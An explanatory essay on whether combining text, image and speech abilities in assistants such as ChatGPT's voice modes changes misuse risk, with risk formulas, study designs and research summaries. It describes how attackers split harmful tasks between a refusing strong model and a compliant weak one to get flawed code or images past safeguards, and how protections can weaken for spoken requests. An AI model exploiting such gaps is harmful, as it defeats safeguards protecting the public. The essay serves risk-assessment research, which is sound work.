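# Whether combining existing AI capabilities into one multimodal system changes risk

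## What is combined in a multimodal assistant, and why is its effect on risk disputed?

A multimodal AI system works with more than one kind of information, or modality. The common modalities are text, images, video and speech, and each can be an input, an output or both. Consumer assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now combine several modalities in one product. A person can type a question, say it aloud, attach a photograph or, in some versions, point a phone's camera at an object. Most of the underlying abilities are older than these products. Software could transcribe speech, read text aloud and recognise objects in photographs long before ChatGPT appeared.

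People disagree about whether combining modalities makes AI more dangerous. The capability view holds that a combined system can do harmful tasks that its separate parts could not, or makes harmful tasks much easier. The safeguard view holds that the abilities stay much the same, but protections built for one modality weaken when several are combined. The deployment view holds that the change is mostly outside the model, in who uses the system, how much, for what, and what people believe about it. Which view looks plausible depends partly on what engineers have joined together, and in ChatGPT's case that has changed twice.

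### One spoken question, three designs

Suppose someone cooking at home asks an assistant in a worried voice, "Can I leave this pan on the heat?" A smoke alarm is beeping and a child is talking nearby.

ChatGPT's first voice feature answered a spoken question with a pipeline, a chain of separate models. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the announcement of the model that replaced this pipeline, describes its three stages. A small model transcribed the audio into text, a language model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) wrote a reply to that text, and another small model converted the reply to audio. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

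The language model does all the reasoning in this chain, but it receives only text. Transcription, the first stage, removes the alarm, the worry in the voice and the presence of a second speaker. A more capable language model would not have helped, because no later stage can recover what the transcript leaves out. The output is limited in a similar way, since GPT-4 could write a joke but could not produce the sound of laughter.

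GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, is a native multimodal model, meaning a single neural network trained on text, images and sound together that takes in and produces all three directly. The recording of the question goes into the same network that composes the answer, so the alarm can affect the answer, though it may not. The average delay fell to 320 milliseconds, about a seventeenth of the wait with GPT-4 and close to the usual pause in conversation.

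Other gains were uneven. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo, the company's previous flagship, on English text and code. It was better in other languages and at understanding images and sound, and it cost developers half as much. The public got the combination in stages. At launch, GPT-4o accepted text and images and answered in text. Live video and screen sharing reached paying subscribers only on 12 December 2024, seven months after the first demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finally launches screen and live video observation for paying ChatGPT users* (2024).

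The native design also had weaknesses. It still worked in turns and treated silence as the end of a turn, so it might start talking when a cook paused to look at the pan. It was also harder to update, because engineers can replace the language model in a pipeline and leave the rest alone, whereas a native voice model has to be retrained or replaced as a whole. In the blog post *Introducing GPT‑Live*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026. By then, the old pipeline, which OpenAI had kept as an option, was giving spoken access to the much newer GPT-5.5 Instant.

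OpenAI designed its next system to keep the advantages of both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), published on 8 July, presents a full-duplex voice model, meaning one that takes in sound continuously while it produces sound. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. If the cook adds "it's full of oil" while the assistant is speaking, the assistant can change its sentence partway through. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a larger model and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. At launch the larger model was GPT-5.5. Since 9 September it can be GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Outside developers can also attach another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

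One product can be both a native model and a combination of models. A single network for sound and text handles the conversation. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, a separate model does the hard thinking, sharing the conversation's context but running on its own. Developers other than OpenAI introduced both features. The same article traces full-duplex speech to Moshi, a 2024 model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and finds the split between a talking part and a thinking part in earlier systems from Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab.

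Because of this structure, most of GPT-Live-1's gain over the previous voice mode on difficult questions comes from the model at the back, not from better speech. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.2 percent, against 45.3 percent for the previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, which tests searches for facts that are hard to find, it scored 75.2 percent against 0.7 percent. These comparisons set a 2026 reasoning model against a voice model from 2024. Users gained the ability to reach the newer model's intelligence by talking, without the stilted rhythm of the old pipeline.

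### What the current product takes in

GPT-Live supports fewer types of input and output than GPT-4o nominally did. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the technical page for developers, lists audio and text as inputs and outputs and marks images and video as unsupported. GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on 19 November 2026, has the same limits. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) reports that any work with pictures has to go through another model with vision.

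Yet a ChatGPT user can attach a photograph of the pan during a spoken conversation and get a spoken answer about it. *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, confirms that the Live setting works with text and images in the same chat. The voice model cannot take in the photograph, so some other model must be examining it. This matters a great deal to anyone trying to establish where an ability comes from, or which model's safety training covers it.

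To show the pan through the phone's camera while talking, the user has to switch from Live to Advanced in the settings. Advanced is the older, turn-based design, and it still offers video and screen sharing to eligible subscribers. A third setting, Standard, still transcribes speech before generating a response. The app therefore offers all three designs under one name. When GPT-Live came out, Google's Gemini Live already offered continuous conversation with camera and screen sharing.

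The combination also includes access to other software. OpenAI now lets Live use a person's connected apps, and in the part of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks, a spoken request can start work on a document or in a web browser. If an action needs approval, the user must tap a control on the screen because the system does not accept spoken approval.

### The argument in 2024 and since

All three views appeared in the public reaction to GPT-4o within days of its launch, though few people expressing them were writing about catastrophe.

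Enthusiasts argued that the best earlier models had been good at only one or two modalities. They said a single model that could listen, watch a screen and reply at conversational speed could do jobs no chain of tools had done well, such as tutoring a child while looking at the child's exercise or answering the phone for someone. They also expected later models trained on much more sound and video to improve at all kinds of tasks, by analogy with people, who learn from several senses together.

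The argument that combination increases danger is that some harmful tasks depend on timing or on information that words do not carry. A phone scammer adjusts to the hesitation in a victim's voice. A novice in a laboratory may be unable to say what has gone wrong, but could hold up the flask. A pipeline that pauses for five seconds and passes only text between its components will fail at such tasks, however good the components are. If the pause is cut to a third of a second and the sound and images reach the component that reasons, people gain an ability they lacked before, even though every component was already on the market.

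Sceptics saw nothing new in the same demonstration. Google had shown a native multimodal model the previous December, Skype had offered live translation years earlier, and any competent programmer could make a chatbot stop when interrupted. GPT-4o also still invented facts. On this view, OpenAI had engineered existing pieces into a very good product but had not built a more capable model. Early users who cared mostly about text tended to agree, and some found GPT-4o faster than GPT-4 but worse at writing code.

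The two camps accepted most of the same facts but disagreed over whether speed and smoothness count as a capability. The answer surely depends on the task, since five seconds of silence ruins a telephone call but makes no difference to someone reading a written procedure.

The clearest support for the safeguard view came from the developer's own announcement. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's audio presented "a variety of novel risks" and gave this as a reason for holding the voice back. It had asked more than 70 outside experts to look for risks "introduced or amplified by the newly added modalities". An amplified risk is an existing one that gets worse, such as when the model refuses a written request but grants the same request when it is spoken. An introduced risk has no counterpart in text. For example, a reply in a copied voice can do harm even if its words are harmless, so OpenAI limited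 GPT-4o to preset voices.

There is a structural reason to take this view seriously. In a pipeline, everything passes through text on the way in and on the way out. This loses sounds such as a smoke alarm, but it lets a filter that reads text inspect all of what remains. A native model skips the text step, so its developer has to train and test protections on sound and pictures directly. Full-duplex speech is also harder to check in time, because the user may hear part of a bad answer before the whole answer has been checked. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new voice models, describes checks that run during the conversation and can redirect a reply, cut it off or end the call. When GPT-Live hands work to another model, that model's safety training applies. A product built this way has several sets of protections, and the set that applies may change from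 one sentence to the next.

However, a new modality does not necessarily create a vulnerability. A model that has learned to decline a harmful request because of its meaning may decline it in any form, and a company that expects problems with speech can prepare for them. Testing is needed to show how well the protections carry over. In 2024, critics complained that OpenAI had announced its safety evaluation of GPT-4o without publishing the tests behind it, which left outsiders unable to judge how well that model's protections carried over.

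The deployment view grew out of the sceptical one. Writers who saw no advance in the model still expected it to carry AI much further into ordinary life. The terms of the release supported this expectation, since OpenAI put GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT and presented wider access to a GPT-4-level model as one of the main results. Voice also lets people use AI when they wouldn't type, such as while driving or putting a child to bed, and by July 2026 more than 150 million people a week were talking or dictating to ChatGPT. Integration also makes voice assistants much less work to build, so more companies will build them. In a testimonial chosen by OpenAI, for example, the technical head of a healthcare company that already had a voice assistant reports removing 23,000 lines of code by replacing its chained system with GPT-Live-1.

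People's beliefs about the system also matter to its risk. During the 2024 demonstrations, a presenter held up a sign declaring love for ChatGPT, and the voice responded as though flattered. One forum commenter objected that OpenAI had set out to make the model sound human and to make users like it, without considering the combined effect. The commenter did not think human survival was at stake, but worried about the habits the industry was forming. This objection did not depend on the model being more intelligent. The claim that combining capabilities "only changes how AI is used" is therefore not reassuring, though people sometimes offer it as reassurance.

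### How the views fit together

The three positions sound like rivals, but each concerns a different quantity. For a harm that somebody has to attempt, a rough accounting is

expected harm = N × p × s × h

where N is the number of attempts, p the share of them that safeguards let through, s the chance that an attempt which gets through succeeds, and h the damage done by a success. The capability view predicts a rise in s, or in h. The safeguard view predicts a rise in p. The deployment view is mostly about N, and about the kinds of people and purposes that make it up.

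In an invented example, 5 percent of 1,000 attempts get past the safeguards and 10 percent of those succeed, which gives five successes. Suppose that adding a voice leaves the model's abilities unchanged but doubles both the number of attempts and the share that gets past the safeguards. There would then be 20 successes, or 40 if the voice also doubled the chance of success. Because these quantities multiply, proponents of each view can be right about the one they focus on and still misjudge the total by ignoring the others.

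The accounting is crude, partly because the quantities influence one another. People try more often when their attempts succeed, for example. It also fits some harms poorly. A user who grows dependent on a friendly voice has not attempted to cause harm, and there may be no request for the model to refuse.

It does show why the answer could differ between harms. If a system cannot help a novice make a weapon that kills thousands, s is zero for that harm, and adding users or weakening refusals does not change the product. The product rises only if sight and speech lift s above zero. People commit telephone fraud without any AI, so s is already well above zero for that harm, and a rise in N or p is enough to produce more victims.

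## How could one tell whether a combination adds risk?

Adding sight to a chatbot could make it more dangerous in two ways, which arguments about multimodal AI often fail to distinguish. Seeing and writing may complement each other, so that a person with both kinds of help does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Or a single product that does both may be more dangerous than two separate programs. Either can be true without the other. If people get the full benefit by copying an image program's output into a text chatbot, the abilities complement each other, but combining them in one product adds no risk.

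### The interaction effect and the integration effect

The interaction effect measures how far two abilities complement each other. Let R be the rate of some harmful outcome, such as the share of attempts that succeed, and let A and B be the abilities. Then

interaction effect = R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

The formula compares the rate with both abilities to the rate expected if their effects added up, which is the unaided rate plus what A and B each add alone. Epidemiologists use the same expression for pairs of risk factors and call it the interaction contrast (*Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*).

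The integration effect compares two ways of supplying the same abilities:

integration effect = R(one product) − R(separate tools used together)

In an invented example, 10 percent of novices who attempt a harmful task succeed unaided. The rate is 14 percent with a text chatbot, 12 percent with an image recogniser, and 25 percent with a product that has both abilities. Text help adds 4 points and image help adds 2, so one would expect 16 percent with both. The actual rate is 9 points higher, and that difference is the interaction effect.

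Now suppose another group has the chatbot and the recogniser as separate programs, and 22 percent of its members succeed. The integration effect is 3 points. People could already get the other 6 points of interaction by using the two programs separately, so withdrawing the combined product would not remove them.

The integration effect can also be negative. A developer that sees the whole conversation, including pictures, may catch a plan that two companies would miss if each saw only half of the conversation. If that lowered the success rate with the combined product to 18 percent, the abilities would still complement each other by 2 points, but the product would be 4 points safer than the separate tools.

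These per-attempt rates reflect p, the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, and s, the chance that those succeed, but not N, the number of attempts. Suppose 100 people would go to the trouble of combining two programs, while 300 would try the same thing with a single app. At the rates above, the separate tools lead to 22 successes and the app to 75. Of the 53 extra successes, 9 come from the app's higher success rate and 44 from the 200 extra people. A laboratory study that gives every participant the same task would detect the 3-point difference in success rate but miss the increase in attempts, which accounts for most of the added harm.

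### Adding or multiplying

An interaction can be positive or negative depending on whether the separate effects are added or multiplied. In another invented example, the rate is 10 percent unaided, 20 percent with one ability, 30 percent with the other and 45 percent with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 40 percent, so the interaction is positive, at 5 points. But one ability doubles the unaided rate and the other triples it, so multiplying the effects predicts 60 percent, which makes the interaction negative. Researchers could therefore use the same rates to report either that the abilities reinforce each other or that they interfere with each other, without making a mistake.

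Whenever both abilities raise the rate, multiplying predicts a higher figure than adding, so no result can match both predictions. More generally, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Reporting "an interaction" without naming the scale is therefore not very informative. The earlier example is more robust because the actual rate of 25 percent exceeds both predictions, including the 16.8 percent predicted by multiplying.

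An additive scale is usually better for judging harm because it reflects the number of victims. An interaction of 5 percentage points means 50 more successes per 1,000 attempts. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* mentions a similar argument from public health, that additive interactions are more useful for judging how much an intervention matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for AI too, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

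Multiplying is still useful for explaining a result. If a task has two independent stages and each ability improves a different one, the stages' success rates multiply, which produces an additive interaction even though neither ability improves the other. Because success rates cannot exceed 100 percent, sight can add little once text help alone gets nearly everyone through a task. The interaction will then look small or negative, however well the model interprets images.

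### Models that are safe apart and harmful together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that individually safe models can be harmful in combination. The paper pairs a highly capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker, openly available model that mostly complies but lacks the skill to carry them out. Many harmful projects include a difficult task that looks innocent and an easy one that looks harmful. An attacker can give the difficult task to the capable model and the easy one to the weaker model, without either model's safeguards failing.

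In one test, with 300 programming tasks, the attacker wanted working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the experiment, never produced it. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, succeeded 2 percent of the time from a single prompt and 3.3 percent when it worked in stages. The two models together succeeded 43 percent of the time. The staged run is a control, which shows that dividing up the work was not enough and that the attacker needed both models. An automated attacker with no model produces nothing, so by the formula above the interaction effect is about 39 points.

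Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B went from 24 percent alone to 50 percent with Opus, but the related Mixtral 8x7B went only from 25 to 31 percent. On hacking scripts, Mixtral's rate rose from 11 to 22 percent with Opus. On nude images set in unrealistic scenes, an open image generator went from 2 percent alone to 30 percent with OpenAI's DALL‑E 3.

The researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which system had made each one. For the code, they used GPT-4 as the judge, and a language model had written the tasks. They list both as limitations. Errors by the judge could easily shift these figures by a few points, but are unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent.

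Later work supports this. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025), which tests models on questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity, reports that strong models with good safeguards raised a weak model's performance by 35 percent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that testing models one at a time can understate the risk. Yet according to *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on attacks against each company's own models and do not mention protections against harmful combinations.

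However, the experiment does not test whether combining modalities is dangerous, because every pair of models worked within one modality, either text or images. The models in each pair differed instead in skill and in willingness to refuse. Jones and colleagues suggest that attackers could also exploit differences in tools or information, but leave this for future work.

They also did not measure integration, because their models were separate throughout. If every part of a single product refused the same requests, an attacker would have no other part to turn to after a refusal, and the product might be safer than what people can assemble themselves. A product that passes work between models with different safety training, as GPT-Live does, is somewhat closer to the experiment, although OpenAI has trained both of GPT-Live's models to refuse.

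### Risk compared with what?

How much risk something adds depends on what it is compared with. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its framework for assessing misuse on this idea, which it calls marginal risk. The framework is for assessing how much risk models that anyone can download add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a model that supplies biological information adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

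The framework has six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the people who might carry it out, then describes the existing risk and the defences already in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete.

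They also worked through two threats in detail. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. They expected such judgements to change as models improved. They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

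An analyst can choose baselines other than the present state of the world. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, lists human performance, the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's current one. For a multimodal product, an analyst could also add two more: the same product without the new modality, and the same abilities in separate tools.

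In the first invented example, the combined product adds 15 points compared with no AI, 11 compared with a text chatbot and 3 compared with separate tools. All three figures are correct. A company deciding whether to combine two programs that everybody already has needs the 3-point figure, while a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has raised the danger needs the 15-point figure.

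Comparing each new system only with the latest technology hides a gradual rise in risk. Suppose the success rate starts at 10 percent, then rises to 14 with chatbots, 22 with image recognisers and 25 with the combined product. The combined product appears to add only 3 points, although the total rise is 15. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may appear safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same gradual rise as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

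Comparison with a competitor has another weakness for harms that grow with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give damage to users' mental health as a likely example. A company that relaxes its protections because a rival's are weaker may add to the total harm, even if its product is no worse than the rival's.

### Five study designs and their confounds

No single kind of study measures everything in the formulas. Each design below changes one thing and is meant to hold the rest constant, but each has a typical confound, which is another difference that could produce the same result.

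Researchers give a model the same requests in writing and read aloud, then compare its answers. The test needs no human participants, so it can be large, and a difference in refusals is direct evidence about p.

The main confound is whether the model hears the request correctly. A model that mishears a harmful request may answer a different, harmless one, which would count as a safety failure if the test only counted refusals. Tests can also depend on computer-generated voices. Billa (2026) notes in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* that these voices have less natural rhythm and intonation than spontaneous speech. A careful test therefore checks what the model heard and scores whether its answer would help anyone cause harm.

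Comparing a pipeline with a native model is meant to show what a system gains by skipping transcription. The usual confound is that the two systems contain different language models. In *RealTalk-CN* (2025), a test of Chinese dialogue, a pipeline built on GPT-4o did best on average, ahead of the native GPT-4o-Audio-mini, although native models were better at picking out details from a request. The averages cannot show whether the pipeline design is better or GPT-4o is the stronger model.

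Billa controlled for this by building each pipeline from the same language model that the native system had inside it. On a set of commonsense questions, the native system Ultravox, which is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, had an agreement score of 0.65 with a pipeline that used a different language model, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score rose to 0.78 when the pipeline used the matching model. Part of the apparent effect of processing sound directly was therefore due to the difference in language models. Outsiders cannot make this correction for a closed product such as Gemini, because they have no access to the language model inside it.

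**Training with the images blanked out.** Researchers can find out what a model learns from pictures by training it twice, once with the pictures and once with blanks in their place. Removing illustrated pages altogether would also remove their text, and *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) suggests that changes in the language data explain much of the difference between multimodal and text-only training. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues therefore kept all the text and blanked only the images.

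One confound remains, because pictures can help during training both by teaching the model something lasting and by giving it clues to the words beside them. Testing the model later on text alone separates these two effects. The design measures ability rather than harm, and it requires training models from scratch, so nobody can apply it to a finished product.

**Randomised trials with one arm per modality.** Trials are the most direct way to estimate uplift because they measure what people achieve with AI. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, that receive different kinds of help. Estimating an interaction takes four arms: no AI, text, images, and both. Estimating the effect of integration takes a fifth arm, in which participants use the text and image tools separately. A trial that only compares text chat with voice chat, such as the one in *How AI and Human Behaviors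 Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), can estimate neither. That trial also adjusts for time spent with the chatbot, which can remove from the estimate any effect voice has because it keeps people talking longer.

The main confound is contamination, which occurs when participants use AI that their arm is not supposed to have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours. Suppose a third of the participants in each arm not assigned the combined product in the invented example secretly use it. The "unaided" success rate would rise from 10 to 15 percent, the product's apparent uplift would fall from 15 points to 10, and the apparent interaction effect would fall from 9 points to 6.

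*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other problems with trials: updates to the model during the study, outside events, and differences between arms in how closely participants follow the instructions. Participants also usually know whether they have an AI assistant, which *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) acknowledges can bias results. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems. They describe emerging remedies, including standard libraries of tasks and tracking the exact version of the system being tested.

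Sample size may be the hardest problem to fix. Studies commonly aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. By that standard, about 100 people per arm are enough to detect the 15-point difference between no AI and the combined product. Detecting the 9-point interaction takes about 490 per arm, because the effect is smaller and the errors in four estimates accumulate. Detecting the 3-point integration effect takes more than 3,100 in each of the two arms compared.

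For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a tenfold stricter limit on false alarms, which would raise the sample needed to test the interaction to about 830 participants per arm. The uplift study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* had five participants, who used AI agents to reproduce published research. A small trial that finds no difference between one product and separate tools is therefore very weak evidence that integration is harmless.

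**Staged releases compared over time.** Companies often add modalities to a product one at a time. ChatGPT users could show GPT-4o photographs months before any of them could show it live video, so one could compare reports of harm before and after the launch of live video. Only this design, of the five, observes N in ordinary life, because people decide for themselves whether to use the product and what for.

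Other changes in the same months can confound a before-and-after comparison. The developer may have updated the model, rivals may have released similar products, and press coverage may have made victims more likely to come forward. A comparison group helps with this. If one country gets live video in March and a similar country gets it in September, the difference between them over the summer is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison in either. But the groups have to be alike, and a company has commercial reasons for choosing who gets a feature first. OpenAI began with paying subscribers, who may differ from other users in how they use the product and how likely they are to misuse it.

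### What the three views predict

A trial of a product as sold could give the same result under the capability view and the safeguard view. If it finds an interaction of 9 points, the combined product may be helping people do something new, or it may be refusing less often. Repeating the trial with versions of the models that never refuse would separate these explanations. The interaction should persist if the capability view is right, but disappear if the safeguard view is right, because in that case only refusals had lowered the other arms' results.

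The deployment view predicts little interaction in either trial when the researchers set the task and the time allowed. A difference should appear once participants can choose how often they use the system and what they use it for.

The table gives the expected result under each view, assuming that view is the complete explanation and the researchers have dealt with the confounds.

| Design | Capability view | Safeguard view | Deployment view |
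|---|---|---|---|
| Same content as text and as speech | Similar refusals; more useful help where tone or background sound matters | Fewer refusals of spoken requests; help of similar quality | Little difference per request |
| Pipeline against native model, same language model inside | Native model succeeds at tasks that depend on sound or timing | Native model grants requests that the pipeline's text filters stop | Similar success on a set task; people use the faster system more |
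| Training with images blanked out | Model trained with pictures gains abilities relevant to harm | Similar abilities; any gap appears only in later tests of refusal | Similar abilities |
| Randomised trial, one arm per modality | Positive interaction that persists when no model refuses | Positive interaction that disappears when no model refuses | Little interaction on set tasks; differences when people choose their own use |
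| Staged releases over time | More attempts succeed among those that get past safeguards | A larger share of harmful requests gets through, until the developer repairs the gap | More users and more attempts, with a similar success rate |

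## Is one model that sees, hears and writes more capable than separate models?

Training one network on text, images and sound could improve its reasoning in general, even on problems given only as text. Or it could leave the reasoning unchanged and give the model more to reason about. The capability view is more alarming in the first case, because every harmful task that takes reasoning would become easier, including tasks that involve no images or sound. In the second case, the added danger is limited to tasks that depend on images or sound, and someone who can describe these well in writing already has much of the benefit.

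### Does training on pictures improve reasoning in text?

The most direct test of the first possibility is the comparison of images with blanks by Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent. The researchers trained six pairs of models from scratch, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. (Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and the active ones are those it uses on any one piece of text.) They trained every model on the same 250 billion tokens, or word fragments, of ordinary text, plus 75 billion tokens of illustrated material, including the pieces of the images. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received meaningless filler in place of each piece of an image, which kept its documents the same length. Both learned only to predict text.

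The researchers then compared the models' loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next:

benefit of images = (loss with blanks − loss with images) ÷ loss with images

On ordinary text, the benefit was effectively zero, averaging −0.006 percent and staying between about −0.1 and +0.13 percent. Average scores on 15 written tests of knowledge, mathematics, logic, coding and other skills were also nearly the same within each pair.

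On the text that accompanied images, the benefit rose from about 3.6 to 8.1 percent as the computation spent on the illustrated material increased 24-fold. It grew roughly as the fourth root of the computation, so doubling the benefit takes about 16 times as much computation. But the benefit could come entirely from the clues a picture gives about its caption.

The researchers tested whether training on images helped the models solve problems without images by giving them spatial tasks written only in words, such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. The largest model trained with images scored 44.3 percent, against 39.9 percent for its counterpart trained without them.

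This is better reasoning, though of a narrow kind. Averaged over the largest models' training, the images added about 3 points on locating objects, 3 on navigation and 5 on planning, but almost nothing on geometry, everyday physics or the relations between objects. In the block-stacking puzzle, the model trained with images solved 27.6 percent of problems, compared with 21 percent for the model trained without them. But the better model also attempted far more impossible steps, often trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. The images seem to have improved its grasp of the target arrangement without making it follow the rules more closely.

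Model size affected scores much more than images did. The smallest model trained on blanks scored 15.1 percent on the spatial problems and the largest scored 39.9 percent, a gain of nearly 25 points, while images added about 4. The advantage of images did not increase steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 at two of the middle sizes and 4.4 at the largest. The researchers caution that their fitted trends do not show what would happen in repeated training runs or beyond the range they tested.

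Comparing images with blanks also does not show how much extra computation the images require, because both models in a pair process documents of the same length. A companion study from July 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues' *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, includes a comparison with models trained on text alone. Adding illustrated material equal to 10, 20 or 30 percent of the text raises total computation by the same percentages. The researchers estimate that the mixed models needed 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent more computation than a text-only model to predict ordinary text equally well.

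The illustrated material therefore helps somewhat with text, because the models catch up before using all the extra computation. But a developer who cared only about text would do better to leave it out. The two studies are consistent if the useful part is the writing around the pictures, since the pictures themselves made no difference to ordinary text in the later experiment.

Neither study included sound or models with more than 3 billion active parameters. The models behind commercial assistants are probably much larger, and some abilities appear only in larger models. For example, no image-trained model with up to 590 million active parameters solved any puzzles with five or more blocks, while the largest solved 16.6 percent of them. Broader benefits from images, or from video with sound, could likewise appear at a larger scale. The results are evidence against a general improvement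 in reasoning at the scales tested, but they do not rule one out in flagship models.

#### Wider transfer in materials science

One study reports that training on images improved reasoning well beyond spatial problems. In *MATRIX*, McGrath, Chong and colleagues (2026) took an open model with 7 billion parameters that could already interpret images and trained it further on materials science. One version learned from written coursework and research questions. Another also learned from laboratory images, such as electron micrographs and X-ray patterns, with explanations of what they show. Both versions then answered questions without any images, and another AI model, GPT-5.1, graded the answers from 0 to 1.

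On research-level questions, the average grade was 0.51 before the extra training, 0.565 after training on the text alone and 0.715 after training on the text and images. But the version trained on images was also trained on the explanations that came with them, so the researchers repeated the training with the same explanations and no images.

| Questions asked in text | Text only | Text and explanations, images removed | Text, explanations and images |
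|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.470 | 0.519 | 0.527 |
| Hypotheses | 0.580 | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| Research reasoning | 0.565 | 0.625 | 0.715 |

Removing the images eliminated 0.09 of the 0.15 gain on research reasoning, so the images seem to account for more than half of it. Nearly all of the gain on theory questions came from the additional writing. The version trained with images was no better at proposing hypotheses than the version trained on text alone.

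Even the gain in research reasoning is uncertain. When McGrath and colleagues attached the wrong images to the explanations, the model scored 0.66, higher than with no images. Mismatched micrographs should teach a model nothing useful, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 may be noise. The full training also raised the model's score on biomedical questions from 43.5 to 71.8 percent, though the training included no biology. The study reports no text-only result for that test, so the improvement may have nothing to do with images.

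The study is still a reason not to treat the Tencent result as conclusive. A micrograph contains details that its caption omits, and learning to explain them might well improve a model's grasp of the subject. Ordinary web images may offer less of this benefit. If the effect is real, it would matter most in sciences where much of the evidence is visual.

#### Text training that improves sight and hearing

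There is stronger evidence for transfer in the opposite direction, from text to video and sound. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts text, images, audio and video, on multiple-choice questions about written scripts. The scripts described the events, speech and sounds in videos, but the training didn't include the videos themselves. The model's average score on nine measures of reasoning about real video and sound rose from 39.8 to 49.4. Training on video and sound raised it only to 47.4 and took more than twice as much computing time.

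The scripts came from real videos, so they might have carried over some knowledge of what videos contain. To test this, the researchers had a text-only model invent the scripts, questions and explanations. Training on this invented material still raised the average to 47.5. It also improved the other three models they tested by 2.8 to 6.6 points.

Training on text did not improve the model's perception. Its average score on tests of simply recognising what was in a recording fell from 77.4 to 76.4 percent, whereas training on video and sound raised it to 79.1 percent. Brief audio-visual training after the text training raised the perception score to 78.5 percent and kept most of the gain in reasoning.

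The simplest explanation is that these models use much of the same reasoning whatever form a problem comes in. Training on text is an efficient way to improve that reasoning, but a model still needs pictures and sounds to learn to see and hear. Cheng and colleagues worked only with open models that could already do both, so their result does not show that text alone is enough. But a company that improves its model's reasoning in text may find that its voice and camera products become more capable too, even though it has added no new modality.

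### Does a talking system reason as well as a writing one?

Early native voice models reasoned worse in speech than in text. Big Bench Audio, a test from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses spoken reasoning questions. GPT-4o answered 92 percent correctly in text but 66 percent when it both heard the questions and spoke the answers. A pipeline, the older design, reasoned better and scored close to the text result. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA, 2025), a set of harder tests, found an average drop of about 40 points from text to voice.

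By May 2026, the gap on Big Bench Audio had closed. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article in The Batch, Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime led with 97.6 percent. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 scored 97.1 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview each scored 96.6 percent. All four scored higher in speech than GPT-4o had in text.

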